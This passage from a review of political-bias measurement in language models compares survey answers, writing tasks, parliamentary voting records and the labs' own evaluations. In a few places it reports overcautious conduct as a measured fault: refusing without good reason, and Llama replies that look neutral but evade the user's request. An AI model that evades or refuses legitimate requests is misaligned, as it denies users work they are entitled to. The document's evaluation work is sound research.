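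The researchers then collected free-text answers on ten other subjects, such as criminal justice, health and cultural taste, and had GPT-4.1 score them from 0 (right) to 1 (left). They also used four closed measures: 159 choices between a left-wing and a right-wing answer, 1,506 Pew survey questions, the Political Compass Test and the Wahl-O-Mat. Most of the 159 choices were on the same subjects as the free text. The first two columns of figures in the table show changes from the original model. The Pew column shows how much closer a model's answers were to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'.

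| Training answers | Free text | Forced choice | Pew questions | Compass, economic | Closest German party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.047 | −8.38 | Greens |
| Left, academic | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.072 | −10.00 | The Left |
| Left, chatbot tone | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.073 | −8.75 | The Left |
| Balanced, academic | −0.05 | −0.10 | 0.034 | −3.50 | Greens |
| Right, academic | −0.20 | −0.27 | 0.008 | −4.00 | Greens |
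| Right, chatbot tone | −0.13 | −0.37 | −0.002 | 1.38 | Free Democrats |

Left-leaning training moved every measure left and right-leaning training moved every measure right, although one right-trained model still agreed most with the Greens. When a sixth version, trained on balanced answers in a chatbot tone, is included, the changes in free text correlate at about 0.95 with the Pew results and 0.94 with forced choice. These correlations are the best evidence that closed answers can predict what a model writes. The training didn't include survey statements, so the models can't have learned the right-wing answers to them directly.

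The sizes of the shifts agree much less well. The right-trained model with the academic tone moved further right in free text than the one with the chatbot tone, but it moved less on all four closed measures. On criminal justice, for example, its free text moved about three times as far (0.32 against 0.11). In forced choice, its share of left-wing answers fell from 96% to 51%, while the chatbot-tone model's fell to 35%. One possible reason is that the chatbot tone encourages a model to mention several viewpoints, which softens its free text but doesn't affect a single-letter answer.

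The balanced model is another example. Its free text moved only a quarter as far as the academic right-trained model's, but the balanced model scored further right on both axes of the compass. The high correlations come mostly from the large difference between left-trained and right-trained models, and they don't show that the compass can reliably rank two models on the same side.

The ends of the compass also distort the measured sizes of the shifts. GPT-4.1 started at −8.38 on an axis that stops at −10, so left-leaning training could move it at most 1.62 points further left. Right-leaning training moved the academic version 4.38 points, although left- and right-leaning training changed free text equally. Sakhawat and colleagues placed GPT-4.1 at −4.99 on the same axis, but they sampled answers, whereas this study read the probabilities of the first word. The two scores differ by more than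 three points, which is a good reason not to combine scores from studies with different methods.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with the smaller Gemma 3 12B, the free-text and forced-choice results sometimes shifted in opposite directions. A version trained to be snobbish about classical music hardly changed in free text (0.013 to the left, with an interval that includes zero), but in forced choice it gave left-wing answers 12 percentage points less often. The Gemma results appear to come from a single ordering, with the right-wing option first. This may explain part of the shift, since GPT-4.1 picked the first option more often than the second, and right-leaning academic training strengthened this tendency.

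Some of the change may also come from word association. The researchers asked the GPT-4.1 models questions such as whether to turn left or right at a fork, or stir clockwise or counterclockwise. The original model chose the "right" kind of answer 47% of the time, compared with about 54% for right-trained models and about 41% for left-trained models.

This kind of training seems to change a model's general persona, which would shift its survey answers and essays together. Ordinary chat models could differ for other reasons. For example, a developer might train a model to decline survey questions about abortion without changing how it summarizes an article on the subject. The correlations from this experiment are therefore probably higher than they would be among commercial models.

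Other evidence from ordinary models is less favourable. Across 14 models, Einwiller and colleagues found no detectable relationship between closed answers and authoritarian replies to realistic requests, though open answers were more closely related to those replies. In 2024, Nunes and colleagues compared GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire with their judgements of concrete wrongdoing. Both models were fairly consistent within each test, but their concrete judgements contradicted the abstract values they had endorsed. Two models are too few for a correlation, and both are long out of date.

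### Writing tasks

The most direct alternative is to measure the stance of text that people might ask a model to write. IssueBench, a collection of test prompts based on real chat logs, combines political issues with templates for essays, letters and similar texts. A model then judges which side each reply takes.

Chalkidis extended this approach to requests for information and opinions, and tested GPT-5.4 mini and Grok 4.3. The prompts covered immigration, climate change, AI adoption and three recent wars, each from two opposing sides and a neutral position. Three judging models rated the replies, giving an average lean on a scale from −2 to 2.

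When a user wanted text that treated climate change as urgent, GPT-5.4 mini's lean was −1.98, almost at the end of the scale. When the user took the other side, the lean was between 0.73 and 1.00. Both results mainly show that the model follows instructions, but the difference between them shows that it argued for urgency more wholeheartedly than against it.

The lean measured with neutral requests depends heavily on their wording, even though such requests would seem to be a better measure of the model's own lean. For information about climate change, the lean was −1.63 with neutral templates and −0.39 with more natural neutral prompts written by another language model. Across all 18 combinations of topic and task, the average distance from the midpoint was 0.48 with the neutral templates and 0.07 with the natural prompts.

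Chalkidis attributes most of the gap to the phrases inserted into the templates. One was "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which seems to imply that a policy response is needed. Another mentioned "the Russian invasion", which implies a judgement of the war. Climate change and Ukraine together accounted for 85% of the difference between the two methods.

Some templates had the opposite fault of not specifying what to argue. With "Write a reply to an article about X", for example, a text meant to support one side could end up neutral. The wording of a writing task therefore needs as much checking as that of a survey item, and the results need as much caution.

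### Votes on parliamentary motions

Real parliamentary motions let researchers compare a model with parties whose positions are well known. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had mostly small, older models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish motions. They removed the motions' introductions, which often contain persuasive language, and told the models to answer only "for" or "against", with "abstain" also allowed for the Spanish motions.

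In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with right-wing conservatives and the far right. The researchers regard the parties' votes as a broader basis than questionnaires, because they cover the full range of business and nobody selected the statements to test an ideology.

That is an advantage in content validity, but a one-word vote is still a forced choice and has that format's faults. A model that votes for everything agrees 70% of the time with a party that supports 70% of motions, and 40% with one that supports 40%. If left-wing parties support more motions, a habit of saying "for" will look like a left-wing lean. Comparing each model with a hypothetical voter who always says "for" would show how much of the agreement comes from this habit.

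Chen and colleagues also placed the models on a map of party positions. They fitted a formula that predicts experts' ratings of the parties on an economic and a cultural axis from the parties' votes, then applied it to the models' votes. The formula accounted for between 81% and 97% of the variation in the parties' ratings. But it assigns a position even to a model whose votes resemble no party's, so the map can mislead. In the Dutch results, for example, the models scored around 5 or 6 on the cultural axis, although they often voted the same way as progressive parties that scored 1 or 2.

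In a further experiment, the researchers gave the models the same motions but attributed them to different parties, a comparison that questionnaires usually leave out. If a model supports 600 of 1,000 motions with no party named and 520 when they are attributed to a particular party, its index for that party is −8. Most of the clear negative values were for right-wing parties, especially with GPT-4o mini. Because the text of the motions stays the same, a general habit of saying "for" can't produce this difference between parties. The results are direct evidence that a party's name can affect a model's judgement, at least for these older models.

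In 2025, David Rozado combined four measures: how closely a model's wording resembles that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, the politics of its policy recommendations, its sentiment towards politicians, and its scores on political questionnaires. A combined score depends less on the faults of any single method. But a model with left-wing survey answers and balanced policy advice could get the same score as one with balanced survey answers and left-wing policy advice, so readers need the separate results too. Another possible measure is how users perceive a model's politics. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which users overwhelmingly perceived popular models as left-leaning. Perceived slant also depends on who is reading.

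### How the laboratories test their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish evaluations of political bias, and neither relies on survey items. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) argues that multiple-choice tests such as the Political Compass cover only a narrow part of everyday use. Its own evaluation has about 500 open-ended questions on 100 topics, with each topic approached from five political angles, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative.

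GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, was also the grader. It checked responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is worse. The worst-case scores of the earlier models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than earlier models.

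The scores from OpenAI's evaluation measure departures from neutral conduct and don't show whether a model leans left or right. A model that answers a survey statement directly could be marked down for expressing an opinion. A model could therefore do well on the evaluation and still score far to the left when a researcher forces it to choose an answer.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies show signs of political bias. Most replies have nothing to do with politics, and if only 1% of replies were political, up to 1% of those could be biased. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October 2026, describes this evaluation as still in use but gives no new scores.

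Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay in favour of a policy and one for an essay against it. A grading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether the two replies are equally helpful and well argued. A later Anthropic safety report also has a section on political bias and even-handedness.

Four of the six models that Anthropic tested in 2025 also took Sakhawat and colleagues' questionnaires:

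| Model | Compass, economic | Compass, social | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −6.5 | −7.8 | 97% |
| GPT-5 | −5.4 | −6.1 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −4.2 | −4.1 | 66% |
| Grok 4 | −0.4 | −5.8 | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most left-wing and most libertarian compass scores of all 26 models, and the highest even-handedness score of the six models Anthropic tested. A comparison of four models under different settings can't establish a correlation, but it shows that a model can lean strongly on a questionnaire and still help both sides equally well.

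Even-handedness scores also depend on the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. The two graders differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one reply looked helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Llama's score of 66% therefore depends partly on whether the grader counts evasion as bias.

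### When survey answers are enough

Short items take less work to run and score than prompts that call for longer replies. Twenty samples of each PI34 statement come to 680 brief answers, which a program can score without a judge. Chalkidis's two sets of prompts required 5,400 longer replies per model and, with three judges, 16,200 ratings. A researcher can also repeat a questionnaire on the day a new model version comes out, and compare its answers with those of thousands of people who answered the same questions. National surveys don't ask respondents for essays, so they offer no similar comparison for a model's longer replies.

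Critics can object that it doesn't matter that short items are inexpensive if the answers don't predict anything users will see, and that people and models can't be compared on the same questionnaire if they interpret or answer it differently. Both objections are sound, but writing tasks have similar problems, because their results also change with wording and they usually have no human benchmark. A reasonable compromise is to use short items to find topics on which models seem to differ, then test those topics with realistic requests.

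Claims that are only about survey answers need no behavioural test. Examples are that a new version of a model agrees with statements about redistribution more often than the old one did, or that a model's forced answers are closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans. These claims still need repeated runs, reworded statements and both orders of the options. If further training changes survey answers a lot, the fine-tuning results make it reasonable to suspect a change in the same direction in what the model writes and does, and to test for it.

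A claim that a model's summaries or advice favour one side needs to be tested on that same task. Success on one task doesn't guarantee success on another, since a model that writes equally good essays for both parties might still judge a motion by the party that proposed it. A company choosing a model to moderate comments should test it on comments that differ only in the speaker's politics. Claims that a model changes its users' opinions need an experiment with users, because even a clearly slanted text may persuade nobody.
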